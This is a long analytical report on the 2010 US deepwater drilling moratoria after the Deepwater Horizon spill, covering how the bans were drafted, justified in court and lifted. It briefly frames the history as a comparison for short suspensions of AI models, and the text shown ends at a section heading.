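# The 2010 Deepwater Horizon Drilling Moratorium: Its Early End and What It Suggests about Short AI Suspensions

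## The spill, the two drilling bans and how they ended

The Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium was a US government suspension of deepwater oil and gas drilling in 2010, after the largest offshore oil spill in the country's history. It covered federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico and the Pacific. Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, ordered the first ban on 28 May. It was to last six months, but a federal court blocked it on 22 June. Salazar replaced it on 12 July with a second ban, due to end on 30 November, which he lifted seven weeks early, on 12 October.

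### The blowout

On 31 March 2010, three weeks before the spill, President Barack Obama and Salazar announced a plan to open more of the seabed to oil companies. The plan included four more sales of drilling rights in the Gulf by 2012, a sale off Virginia, and exploratory drilling in the Arctic that could begin that summer, according to the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Announces Comprehensive Strategy for Offshore Oil and Gas Development* (2010). In his speech, recorded in the White House's *Energy Security and Independence* (2010), Obama said his advisers had studied the decision for more than a year and that the country still needed oil while it built up renewable energy. The officials who later stopped deepwater drilling had just committed themselves to more of it, which is relevant to why they let it start again.

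On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig working for BP, exploded. It had just finished an exploratory well called Macondo, 52 miles from shore in 4,992 feet of water, according to the Interior Department's May safety report, *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf*. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the Department of Commerce's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010). The rig sank two days later, and oil poured out at the seabed.

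Stopping the leak took most of the summer. BP tried to close the valves on the wellhead with underwater robots, but failed. It then lowered a dome over the leak, which became clogged with ice-like crystals of gas and water. Next it pumped heavy drilling mud into the well, a method called a "top kill", and that failed too. BP capped the leak on 15 July, and officials declared the well dead on 19 September. Oil was still flowing when Salazar ordered each of the two bans. He lifted the second three weeks after the well was declared dead.

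### What a drilling ban stops

In the oil industry and the law, "drilling" means only boring a new hole, first to find oil and then to reach it. Once a well starts to produce, the drilling is over, and oil can flow from it for years. A drilling ban therefore barely affects current supply but reduces supply in later years. It also immediately idles the rigs, their crews and the boats that serve them.

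The confusion was common enough in 2010 that the fact-checking site PolitiFact addressed it. In June, Obama said that he had issued a moratorium on deepwater drilling. Farley (2010), in *Obama says he issued a six-month moratorium on deepwater oil drilling*, rated the statement half true because many listeners would think that oil operations in the Gulf had ceased. The moratorium stopped 33 drilling operations, but 72 deepwater platforms kept producing.

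Water depth matters because it determines what equipment a company can use. In shallow water it can use a jack-up rig, which stands on the seabed on legs. Beyond about 500 feet it generally needs a floating rig. Both kinds rely on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams meant to seal an out-of-control well on command or automatically. On many floating rigs the preventer sits on the seabed, where only remotely operated vehicles can reach it. Other floating rigs carry it at the surface, where the weak point is the long high-pressure pipe between the rig and the seabed, because currents flex and fatigue it. If that pipe breaks, oil can escape below the preventer.

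There is no agreed depth at which deep water begins. The first ban used 500 feet, but the safety report behind it mostly used 1,000 feet. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also gave 1,000 feet as a common definition. The difference between the ban and the safety report later caused the government trouble in court.

### Who controls drilling in federal waters

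Until June 2010, the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, issued offshore drilling permits and policed the drilling. Its reputation was poor before the spill and worse after it. At the press conference published as the White House's *Deepwater BP Oil Spill* (2010), Obama spoke of the industry's "cozy and sometimes corrupt relationship with government regulators". That June, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement replaced the agency, under a new director, Michael Bromwich.

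Before drilling, a company must buy a lease, which gives it rights to a tract of seabed. It must also submit an exploration plan, which the regulator had only 30 days to review at the time, and get a separate permit before starting a well. The government can intervene at any stage, and the effects are felt sooner when it intervenes later in the process. Refusing new leases affects drilling that might happen years from now, refusing permits affects the next few months, and ordering a crew to stop work on a half-finished well affects that crew immediately.

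The authority for that last order comes from the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs oil and gas in federal waters. The act and its regulations let the department suspend operations that threaten "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. The regulations also allow a suspension when it is necessary for installing safety equipment. In the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), Salazar argued that the act did not require him to weigh the threatened harm against the economic cost of a halt, and that the halt would pass such a test anyway.

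### From a pause on leases to a ban

The government tightened drilling restrictions in steps over about four weeks. The table shows the full sequence, up to the first new deepwater permit in 2011.

| Date | Event | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2010 | Obama pauses new leases and orders a safety review within 30 days | Almost none at once |
| 6 May 2010 | Salazar halts permits for new wells | Work continues under permits approved before 20 April |
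| 27 May 2010 | Salazar delivers the 30-day report | It recommends new safety rules and a six-month halt |
| 28 May 2010 | First ban | New deepwater drilling must stop, including wells under way |
| 22 June 2010 | A federal judge issues a preliminary injunction | The government may not enforce the first ban |
| 8 July 2010 | An appeals court refuses to stay the injunction | The first ban remains blocked |
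| 12 July 2010 | Second ban | Drilling must stop again, until 30 November at the latest |
| 12 October 2010 | Salazar lifts the second ban | Companies may drill if they meet new conditions |
| 28 February 2011 | The regulator approves its first deepwater permit since the explosion | Work may resume on one halted well |

The pause on leases was mostly symbolic. The review was due in 30 days, and the government had planned no lease sales in that time, according to *Gulf oil spill update* (2010), posted the same day on the environmental law blog Legal Planet.

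The permit halt of 6 May was stricter, but most work in progress could continue. Companies could keep drilling under permits the regulator approved before the explosion, according to the Department of the Interior's *Fact Sheet Regarding Halt on Permits to Drill New Wells* (2010). They could also apply to drill around an obstruction in an existing hole or to steer the hole towards a new target. The department said it had limited the halt because about a third of the oil produced in the United States came from the Gulf.

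That restraint ended with the 30-day report. The department summarised the report's main proposals in *Salazar Calls for New Safety Measures for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. They included independent recertification of every blowout preventer on a floating rig and, within a year, a second set of the rams that cut through pipe and close the well. Seven outside experts had reviewed the draft recommendations, and some later objected that the published report made them appear to endorse the ban.

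The next day, Salazar issued a one-page order, the Department of the Interior's *Suspension of Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) Drilling of New Deepwater Wells* (2010). He found that drilling new deepwater wells posed "an unacceptable threat of serious and irreparable harm" and suspended it for six months. The Minerals Management Service's *Notice to Lessees and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2010), which took effect on 30 May, set out the detailed rules. No company could start a new well in more than 500 feet of water. Companies already drilling, on the 33 wells Obama had mentioned at his press conference, had to stop at the next safe opportunity and secure the well. They had until 5 p.m. on 1 June to submit their plans for doing so. The notice also banned drilling detours around obstructions, which the 6 May halt had allowed.

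The notice allowed BP to keep drilling its two relief wells, which were meant to reach Macondo from the side and plug it. Companies could also repair producing wells, equip finished wells for production, inject water or gas to maintain reservoir pressure, and permanently close wells. Production continued. These exemptions were part of the ban from its first day, so they were not later concessions.

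### The injunction and the second ban

On 7 June Hornbeck Offshore Services and other offshore service companies sued in the federal district court in New Orleans. Fifteen days later the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the ban while the case was being decided. According to Legal Planet's *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010), his central concern was that Salazar had not properly explained why he set the limit at 500 feet or why drilling in deeper water threatened serious damage.

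The government appealed and asked for a stay, which would have put the ban back in force during the appeal. The appeals court refused on 8 July because the government had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and it had given no indication that drilling was about to restart. The judges invited it to apply again if that changed. Salazar had by then announced that he would issue a new ban, so companies probably saw little point in reopening wells that he might close again within weeks. There seems to have been little or no deepwater drilling during the 20 days without an enforceable ban.

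The second ban came with a memorandum of more than twenty pages. Salazar suspended drilling that used a blowout preventer on the seabed or at the surface of a floating rig, instead of defining the ban by depth. He called the old 500-foot line a "shorthand proxy" for the same risks and described the two definitions as "functionally equivalent". The exemptions were much the same as in May. Industry representatives had asked him to allow supposedly safer kinds of well, such as new wells into known reservoirs, but he refused for the time being. The second ban was due to end on 30 November, the same date as the first, which was to last six months from the notice of 30 May.

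Salazar reserved the right to lift the ban early if the regulator assured him that drilling was safe enough, that the industry could contain a deepwater blowout, and that there were enough ships and equipment to respond to a second spill while the first was still occupying most of them. He told Bromwich to hold public meetings and report by the end of October.

Bromwich reported on 1 October and recommended lifting the ban completely. Salazar agreed eleven days later, in the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. He cited new drilling rules announced on 30 September, better methods of containing a blowout, and the clean-up equipment that had become available since BP capped the well. Before drilling, a company had to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout, and its chief executive had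 to certify that the company complied with all the rules.

Companies could now apply for permits to drill, but the regulator approved no deepwater permit for another 139 days, a delay that critics called a de facto moratorium. BOEMRE (2011), as the regulator was by then called, announced that the first permit went to Noble Energy for a well in 6,500 feet of water. Noble had begun the well four days before the Deepwater Horizon exploded and had stopped work on 12 June under the first ban. The permit allowed it to drill around the plugs it had set when it stopped.

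### The claim to be tested

The history of the drilling ban raises three questions that can have different answers: whether the ban became narrower, whether it ended quickly, and whether the interests it hurt brought those changes about. A common reading combines them into one story, in which the government acted boldly in an emergency and then gave way, as those interests got the ban narrowed and reversed within months. This reading has drawn new attention because AI systems now face short suspensions too, including one of 18 days in June 2026 that covered two models from the developer Anthropic, and people want to know whether such measures tend to last.

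Whether the ban was narrowed depends on what companies could do under each version. Defining the ban by equipment instead of water depth would count as a retreat only if it freed rigs that the first ban had stopped, and Salazar maintained that the two definitions had the same effect. Obama and Salazar had chosen from the start to exempt production.

How quickly the suspension ended depends on which end point is used. The first ban lasted 25 days before the injunction, and the second lasted 92. Including the gap between them, 137 days passed from 28 May to the lifting of the second ban on 12 October, compared with the 186 days Salazar had planned. The first new permit came nine months after 28 May, which was longer than any suspension he had announced.

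The hardest question to settle is why the bans ended. Companies with money at stake clearly won the injunction against the first ban, but they lost its benefit when Salazar issued a new order 20 days later. His reason for lifting the second ban in October is less clear. The well was dead and the new rules were out, which fits the tests he had set in July. But the State of Louisiana had also sent him its objections on economic grounds, and officials who give way to pressure seldom say so. Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence from outside his memoranda about how much pressure he faced and whether it influenced his decision.

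## Government records: how the ban was decided, justified and lifted

The record of how officials wrote the first ban is unusually full because Republicans in Congress suspected them of passing it off as the advice of engineers and spent two years trying to prove it. Their inquiries produced drafts, interviews and the times of individual emails. The record of the October decision to lift the moratorium contains little beyond Salazar's own explanation.

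### The draft the engineers reviewed

Salazar put his counsellor, Steve Black, in charge of the 30-day report. Black wanted outside experts to check its safety recommendations, and a member of the National Academy of Engineering gave him seven names. He also recruited reviewers from industry and universities, according to *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the report of a later inquiry by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General. On the morning of 25 May his staff sent the reviewers a full draft. They discussed it by telephone at 5 p.m. that day, according to a calendar entry in a file of records that opens with the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board*.

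The draft included a milder moratorium than the one the government later imposed. Eight of the experts quoted the draft in a joint objection, *Our Views Are Not Appropriately Represented* (Arnold, Bea, Baugh and colleagues, 2010). For six months, the government would have refused permits for new exploratory wells in 1,000 feet of water or more. The 33 wells under way would have paused only while crews ran extra tests on the blowout preventers and the barriers inside the wells.

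| Version | New wells | The 33 wells under way |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 25 May | No permits for exploratory wells at 1,000 feet or more, for six months | Pause for testing |
| Published summary, 27 May | No permits for wells drilled from floating rigs, for six months | Stop for six months |
| First ban, 28 May | No drilling in more than 500 feet of water, for six months | Stop for six months |
| Second ban, 12 July | No drilling with a blowout preventer on the seabed or at the surface of a floating rig, until 30 November | Stop until 30 November |

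Officials had widened the ban in three ways by the time it took effect. They extended it from exploratory wells to all new wells, lowered the water-depth threshold from 1,000 feet to 500, and turned a pause for testing at the 33 wells into a six-month stop. The last change probably had the highest immediate cost for companies, because it idled rigs that were already drilling.

It is hard to say how soon those wells would have restarted under the draft. According to the Department of the Interior's July memorandum, the regulator inspected 29 rigs after the explosion and found no infractions on 27 of them, which suggests the pause would have been short. But tougher tests on BP's relief wells had revealed unexpected faults in their blowout preventers, and other rigs might have failed the same tests.

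The draft may have contained a procedure for restarting drilling. At a hearing in September 2012, published as the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Committee Oversight of Department of the Interior* (2013), the Republican Bill Flores described an appendix that committee staff had read but could not copy. It appeared to let companies resume drilling once they met a list of safety requirements. In the published version of the draft, the appendix instead listed the experts consulted. Black's assistant, Neal Kemkar, told Flores he could not recall who wrote the original appendix or whether it reached the White House.

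Salazar seems to have wanted the wider ban while the engineers were still discussing the narrower one. Black told investigators that Salazar had sent Obama a memorandum recommending a six-month halt to current deepwater drilling, and had then met him on the evening of 25 May. (The investigators' report gives the day as Wednesday, but 25 May was a Tuesday, which fits the day of drafting that followed.) Obama wanted to "sleep on" the idea. Salazar told Black to write two summaries of the safety report, one with the ban and one without, and the next morning told him to go ahead with the ban.

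Few others had a say in this. Elizabeth Birnbaum, who ran the Minerals Management Service, told investigators she learned of the recommendation only when her deputy brought her the report to approve. Kemkar said nobody had asked the engineers for their view of a moratorium, although Black remembered some discussion of its possible terms. Black called the gap between 1,000 feet and 500 feet "a little disconnect", and neither he nor Kemkar explained who had chosen the stricter terms.

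The moratorium grew, at least between the draft and the order, although the common reading is that a bold measure shrank under pressure. The engineers, several of whom worked in the oil industry, preferred a version that never took effect.

### The edit of 27 May

The body of the 30-day report contained only safety recommendations. The ban appeared in the executive summary, which officials were still rewriting the night before publication. Kemkar confirmed the sequence of edits at the 2012 hearing.

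In the draft the engineers saw, the moratorium had its own subheading, which marked it as an addition to the safety recommendations. Black deleted the subheading, but the moratorium still came after a page-long chart of the safety recommendations. Kemkar then moved the moratorium above the chart because he thought Salazar's decision deserved prominence. The sentence about peer review stayed below the chart, so it still appeared to refer to the chart. Black emailed the summary to the White House in that order at 11:38 p.m. on 26 May.

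At 2:13 a.m. the White House returned two edited versions. Joseph Aldy, the official handling the text there, had moved the chart to the end. The statement that seven experts had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report" now came immediately after the recommendation to stop drilling on the 33 wells for six months. It was still there when the department published *Increased Safety Measures for Energy Development on the Outer Continental Shelf* later that day.

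The sentence was literally true, because the recommendations in the body of the report had been peer-reviewed and did not include the ban. Few readers would have made that distinction. Kemkar said he had not noticed the implication at the time.

The reordering has an innocent explanation. Carol Browner, Obama's adviser on energy and climate, thought the summary did not set out the recommendations and their deadlines well enough, so her staff rewrote parts of it. But Black had included the peer-review sentence because Salazar wanted to stress that outside experts had checked the report. Black read the final version and saw nothing wrong with it. Officials had formally signed off on the draft summary, but not the final one.

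### The engineers' objection and the apology

The first complaint came at about 2:30 that afternoon, when Kenneth Arnold, an engineer who had worked on the report as a paid consultant, emailed Kemkar to say that he disagreed with the ban. Kemkar suggested to Black that they wait before replying, and Black agreed. Kemkar later pointed out that in this email Arnold had objected to the policy, not to where the sentence was placed.

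In their joint objection, Arnold and colleagues broadly supported the safety recommendations and accepted the limited moratorium in the draft, but rejected what they called a blanket moratorium. They argued that an improbable chain of human errors and equipment failures had caused the blowout, so stopping every other rig would "not measurably reduce risk further" and might do more economic damage than the spill. In a letter to Gulf politicians, quoted in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Drilling Bits of Fiction* (2010), the reviewers added that Salazar should not use their names "to justify his political decisions".

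Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House committee, later noted that most of the reviewers had ties to offshore drilling. Those ties are a reason for caution about their view of the ban, but their complaint about the summary was correct regardless. The department conceded this in a letter on 3 June, acknowledging that it had never asked them about the moratorium. Salazar apologised by telephone in mid-June and in person the following week.

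Investigators spoke to three of the reviewers. All three accepted that the wording was a mistake, though one added that he did not really know. They still had reservations about how Salazar had reached the decision, and one asked why the department had sought peer review for every safety recommendation but not for a measure with such large effects. The department never corrected the document, and the online version still had the misleading order in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading*.

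### What the Inspector General found

Mary Kendall, the department's acting Inspector General, investigated at the request of Republican members of Congress and reported in November 2010. She found that the White House edit had created the impression that the engineers had reviewed the ban. Every Interior official her staff interviewed denied intending this. Kendall told Salazar in a covering memorandum (Kendall 2010, *Report of Investigation*) that the department had "not definitively violated" the Information Quality Act, which requires agencies to meet accuracy standards in what they publish. Her reasons were that the ban was not in the body of the department's report, the summary did not claim the engineers had approved anything, and the department had apologised.

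Kendall found no evidence of intent behind the edit in the emails between the department and the White House, but she had no power to make White House staff give interviews, and she did not establish that it was an accident. She also did not examine whether the ban was justified. The House Republicans who requested the inquiry had told her, "we are not asking you to investigate the moratorium."

Two years later some of the same Republicans, whose party now controlled the House, decided that Kendall's inquiry had not been thorough enough. The House Committee on Natural Resources' *Oversight of the Actions, Independence and Accountability of the Acting Inspector General* (2013), the record of an August 2012 hearing, sets out their case. The chairman, Doc Hastings, complained that investigators had not interviewed Salazar or anyone at the White House and had not obtained every relevant document.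 He also thought Kendall had a conflict of interest. She sat on a safety board that Salazar had created after the explosion, and the department had invited her to the engineers' call on 25 May.

His best evidence came from Kendall's own office. The agent in charge of the case had written to a colleague that he believed the editing "WAS intentional" and was done by an overzealous White House staffer. He also wrote that "we simply were not allowed to pursue the matter" at the White House.

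Kendall replied that she had asked whether the White House official would be available and had received no answer. She said the agent had never raised his concerns with her. In an email about the draft report, he had told her that "the jury will always remain out" on the question of intent. She said she had joined the meetings only to learn about deepwater drilling and saw no reason why she should have stood aside. Earlier that year, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2012) had told Hastings that it had not reopened the case because it had received no new evidence.

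The Republicans were right that the inquiry was thin. Investigators never questioned the official who made the last edit or the secretary who had asked for the peer review to be stressed. They also did not interview Birnbaum's deputy, Mary Katherine Ishee, although Birnbaum had suggested it. But in the emails, as Hastings and Kendall quoted them, the agent stated a belief about intent without offering proof. The sequence that Kemkar confirmed looks more like an accident, because the two passages came together only after three people had each made a change that seemed harmless.

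The edit, in which the oil companies had no part, hurt the government's case whether or not anyone intended it to. It gave opponents of the ban a documented misstatement in the government's main supporting report, and the judge who blocked the ban in June cited that misstatement.

### The second ban compared with the first

Salazar justified the July ban far more fully than the May ban. He gave three grounds for it and argued that each was sufficient on its own.

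The first was drilling safety. Nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had failed, and investigators could not examine it because it was still on the seabed. The engineers had treated Macondo as a rare event, but Salazar answered that "we simply do not know if the BP situation is unique". He pointed to the faults in the relief wells' blowout preventers and noted that the few companies that make the equipment tend to use standard parts. He conceded that deepwater drilling had a good safety record and that most rigs had passed inspection, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its most recent inspections, so he saw little assurance in a pass.

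His other reasons concerned what would happen after a second blowout. BP had failed to contain its well in more than 80 days, even with help from other oil companies, and a deepwater well can flow five to ten times as fast as a shallow one. The cleanup boats, booms and skimmers were already in use on BP's spill. A House subcommittee had reviewed the response plans of five major oil companies, including BP, and concluded that the others were no better prepared.

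These arguments are stronger than those in the May order, partly because two of them do not depend on what caused the accident. Even if Macondo was a freak event, another blowout that summer would have been very hard to stop or clean up. Those two arguments would lose most of their force once the well was permanently sealed and the equipment was available again.

Salazar also explained the end date. New safety rules were due by 24 September, 120 days after the 30-day report, and recommendations from technical working groups were due by 23 November, 180 days after it. The hurricane season ends on 30 November. He wanted companies to have time to comply with the new rules, and he asked Bromwich to report by 31 October. On that schedule he would have most of what he was waiting for well before the ban expired, so an early end was a real possibility from the day he signed the order. The Interior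 Department said publicly in *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) that Bromwich's work could identify conditions for resuming "certain deepwater drilling activities".

Whether the second ban was narrower than the first depends on two unusual cases. Both bans covered floating rigs in more than 500 feet of water, and nearly all drilling at that depth uses them. But a platform can stand on the seabed in somewhat more than 500 feet of water, and Salazar said companies switch to floating production platforms at about 1,000 feet. Only the first ban covered new wells drilled from such a fixed platform with the blowout preventer at the surface. The second ban added floating rigs working in less than 500 feet of water.

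Salazar called the two definitions "functionally equivalent", which was close to true but not exact. The first ban stopped work on 33 wells, and the second directly affected 33 rigs, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Issues New Deepwater Drilling Suspension* (2010), a law firm's note to clients. The second ban did not free the idle rigs, but it could have been slightly narrower for future work, because a count of rigs already in the Gulf could miss wells that a company might later have started from a fixed platform.

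The first ban never covered shallow water, but confusion on this point may have made it look wider than it was. The earlier permit halt, of 6 May, had applied to "any new offshore drilling activity", according to a department announcement quoted by the Center for Biological Diversity (2010). After the deepwater ban replaced it, the regulator withdrew five shallow-water permits, two of which it had issued only the day before. A regional supervisor told companies that he could approve no drilling at any depth, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Interior denies it has extended drilling freeze shallow gulf waters*. A department spokesman then announced that shallow-water drilling could continue if companies met the new safety requirements. The department repeated this in July when it announced the second ban, and someone who had followed only the news could easily have mistaken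 it for a concession.

### Why Salazar lifted the ban in October

Bromwich held eight public forums around the country and reported a month early. He gave Salazar several options for changing or ending the ban and recommended "Option 2", which was to lift it completely. Salazar did not describe the rejected options in the Department of the Interior's October memorandum, so it is unclear how seriously he considered reopening only the safer kinds of well.

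He justified the decision by going back to his three grounds from July. Progress on them was uneven.

Spill response had improved the most. BP's well had been sealed, and far fewer ships and crews were still working on the clean-up. This largely removed that part of the case for a ban, regardless of the politics.

Salazar could point to two new rules on drilling safety. One set standards for well design, drilling fluids and the testing of blowout preventers. The other gave every company a year to adopt a system for managing safety at work. But he lifted the ban without requiring a second set of pipe-cutting rams, one of the main improvements in the 30-day report. The department had planned in May to require them by emergency rule, but in October Salazar listed them among future measures that would bring "additional marginal improvements in safety". The cause of the accident was also still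 under investigation. In July he had called not knowing the cause an unacceptable risk in itself, but in October he wrote that the new rules dealt with the "suspected root causes".

Containment of a future spill depended mostly on promises. BP had agreed to lend the equipment it had developed during the spill, and the major oil companies had committed $1 billion to design and develop a new containment system. Salazar had written in July that it might not be necessary to wait for the industry to build its full capability, as long as it had workable plans. His October decision was consistent with that test, which the industry could pass without having built the new system.

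The conditions he attached filled part of the gap. Besides the containment commitments and the chief executive's certificate, a company had to comply with two safety and environmental notices the regulator had issued in June. The regulator also intended to inspect each deepwater operation and test its blowout preventer before drilling resumed, then monitor the riskiest stages on the rig and through live drilling data. The Interior Department's *Salazar* (2010) quotes Bromwich as justifying the end of the whole ban on the grounds that the risks had fallen enough "to allow drilling under existing and new regulations". Because every well would be checked, he may have seen less need to keep the ban on some types of drilling.

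The department was still working out how to enforce one of these conditions, the containment commitments, and Salazar expected to have that settled "in the near future". He had lifted the ban in full, but the regulator still had good reason to refuse permits, and this was one cause of the long delay that followed.

On the written evidence, Salazar had met the purposes he set out in July well enough to justify lifting the ban in October. He could also have justified keeping it until 30 November by citing the missing rams and the unfinished containment system.

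Memoranda record the order of events and the reasons an official was prepared to defend in court, but the May decision shows how much they can leave out. The public knows that Obama wanted a night to think, and that an aide prepared one summary with a ban and one without, only because a misplaced sentence led to an investigation. Even then, the department refused to give Congress its emails with the White House. No comparable inquiry covered October, when Salazar lifted the ban three weeks before the midterm elections. If anyone urged him to act before the vote, they would have done so in private messages or conversations rather than in a memorandum written for publication.

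## Court records: Hornbeck Offshore v. Salazar

The lawsuit against the first ban was the most direct attempt by affected companies to end it. They won an injunction within 15 days of suing, and the case continued until 2013, but no court gave a final ruling on whether either ban was lawful.

### Who sued

The companies that sued supported offshore drilling but did not drill for oil themselves. Hornbeck Offshore Services owned vessels that supplied deepwater rigs and had contracts with nearly all the operators of the 33 halted wells, according to *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), an appeals court opinion from the end of the case. About 40 other companies joined the suit, most of them parts of three groups that built ships, ran vessels or provided services on shore. Judge Martin Feldman wrote that the companies together employed more than 11,875 people in *Order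 and Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), the opinion in which he blocked the ban.

The big oil producers did not join the lawsuit. They may have had less reason to sue than the owners of supply vessels, because their oil would still be in the ground when the ban ended, while a vessel owner could never recover the income lost over six idle months. The producers also depended on the regulator for future permits, which may have discouraged them from suing.

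Louisiana filed a brief supporting the companies, but a team the state had set up to study the ban asked Obama and Salazar to shorten it to at most 30 days, during which federal inspectors would check the rigs. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2010) quoted this request as proof that even the state disputed only the length of the ban. Five environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and Defenders of Wildlife, joined the case on the government's side.

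### The government's defence

The U.S. Department of the Interior filed the government's main brief, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, on 16 June. The government's lawyers first asked the court to dismiss the case because the offshore drilling act requires sworn notice 60 days before a lawsuit. Feldman held that the companies were suing under a different law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which has no such requirement.

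Salazar's lawyers argued that he had wide discretion to impose the ban and had used it sparingly. The regulations allowed suspensions of up to five years, but he had chosen six months, exempted production and kept the power to end the ban sooner. They also argued that either of his two grounds, the threat of serious harm or the need to install safety equipment, would have been enough to justify it.

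The companies complained that neither the 30-day report nor Salazar's one-page order explained the ban. Salazar's lawyers replied that no law required him to write a formal justification, as long as a court could find his reasons in the documents his department had considered. But the department had not finished assembling those documents. It offered sworn statements from Steve Black and the deputy secretary, David Hayes, with some of the documents attached.

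The department was short of time partly because Feldman had moved the hearing from 28 July to 21 June at the companies' request. When the government asked him to restore the July date, he refused, writing that delay "would be irresponsible".

### The legal tests

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation of how they led to its choice, not whether the decision was wise. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety that Feldman relied on, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency for ignoring an obvious alternative.

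A judge must not supply reasons that an agency did not give, and must ignore reasons the agency thought of only after someone sued. But he should uphold a poorly explained decision "if the agency's path may be reasonably discerned". Feldman quoted that rule, and the main dispute about his ruling is whether he followed it.

The companies wanted an injunction before trial, so they had to pass four tests:

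1. They would probably win the case.
2. Without an injunction, they faced a substantial threat of harm that no later remedy could repair.
3. That harm outweighed any harm the injunction would do to the government.
4. The injunction would not damage the public interest.

Feldman therefore ruled only that the ban was probably arbitrary, and he did so without the full record.

### Why Feldman thought the ban was probably arbitrary

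The moratorium's 500-foot depth threshold first appeared in the regulator's notice to oil companies. The 30-day report described the added risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet and never mentioned 500 feet. The government's lawyers explained that 500 feet is about the limit for jack-up rigs, which are safer than floating rigs. A presentation by a shallow-water drilling group, which the department had considered, gave reasons for the difference in safety, such as jack-up rigs having their blowout preventers at the surface.

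Feldman accepted that drilling beyond 500 feet requires a floating rig, and he knew that the report's summary had recommended stopping floating rigs. He still found the definition of deep water "confused". Legal Planet's *Stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010) objected that he had cited no evidence that drilling beyond 500 feet was safe. He did not need any, because the department had to explain why it chose 500 feet. But that explanation was not hard to find in the papers he had, so his objection to the definition looks like one of his weaker ones.

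Feldman objected more broadly that the report analysed one accident but the ban punished everyone. At least 19 other companies were operating deepwater rigs, and he found no analysis of the dangers on those rigs. He suggested that Salazar could have suspended individual rigs until each met the new safety rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he wrote, and asked the same about oil tankers, trains and mines.

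The day after the ruling, the government's lawyers responded that the probable causes of the accident were also present on the suspended rigs. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it means that an accident on one machine is evidence about others with the same flaw. Aviation regulators follow this logic when they ground every aircraft of one model, as the US did with the DC-10 in 1979 after an engine fell off one in Chicago. The comparison with aircraft therefore supports Feldman only if the other rigs resembled the Deepwater Horizon no more than one aircraft model resembles another.

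The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) used the judge's tanker example to argue against his ruling. The Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska in 1989, had a single hull. By the Coast Guard's estimate, the ship would have lost 20% to 60% less oil with a double one. Every single-hulled tanker shared that weakness, and the US responded by requiring double hulls. The article also pointed out that the offshore drilling act does not require a separate analysis for each well.

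These replies show that a ban on every floating rig can be rational, but not that Salazar had explained this one. In May nobody knew why the blowout preventer had failed, and Salazar had published no argument that the other rigs shared the fault. His own staff had drafted a milder measure, a pause for testing at the 33 wells, which was close to what Feldman proposed. Salazar rejected it without giving a reason. His failure to explain that rejection was Feldman's best point, and the agency in *State Farm* had lost its case for the same kind of failing.

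The government's papers included tests of shear rams, the pipe-cutting blades in a blowout preventer. In one study, the rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at 3,000 pounds per square inch. A follow-up tried several models on 214 pieces of pipe, and about 16 of the attempts (7.5%) failed below that pressure. Feldman called it "incomprehensible" that these results could show the equipment was unreliable at 500 feet.

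The judge was right that the figures, as he described them, had nothing to do with water depth. Rams that cannot cut pipe are dangerous in shallow water too, so the tests did not justify a 500-foot cutoff. He also asked whether it was rational to treat all equipment as flawed because some was, but a last line of defence that fails about one time in 13 is a serious problem, and nobody could know whether a rig's rams would work without testing them. The results supported stopping each rig until it passed a test much more than they supported stopping every rig for six months.

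Feldman faulted Salazar for ignoring the safety records of the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection after the explosion. He also cited the 30-day report as showing only about three earlier blowouts since 1969, none in the Gulf. That count probably covers only the largest accidents, because he also quoted the report's finding that the rate of blowouts per well had not risen.

The government's lawyers replied that the rigs had passed inspections under the old standards, which the accident had put in doubt. The environmental groups went further and called the regulator incompetent and corrupt. Feldman conceded that passing an inspection might then mean little, but wrote in a footnote that he failed to see how this helped the government. It helps because a regulator cannot use unreliable inspections to pick out the safe rigs. Feldman's rig-by-rig alternative would have had to wait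 for better inspections. The government's lawyers could not easily make this argument, since the inspectors worked for their client.

Feldman wrote that the report described many of the safety measures as immediate but gave no timetable for them and did not explain how long they would take. The government's lawyers said the department needed the six months to bring in new rules and to consider the findings of a presidential commission on the spill. But the commission first met in July and its report was due six months later, after the ban would expire. Salazar did not properly explain the end date until his July memorandum.

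One sentence in the summary made the engineers appear to endorse the ban. Feldman called it "factually incorrect" and dismissed the government's explanation as "hair-splitting". The government's lawyers argued that the engineers' opinion was irrelevant because the law gave the decision to the department. That was a sound legal point, but they were also asking Feldman to find Salazar's unstated reasons in a file the department had compiled, and the misleading sentence gave him a reason to distrust the department.

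### Deference and the risk of a second spill

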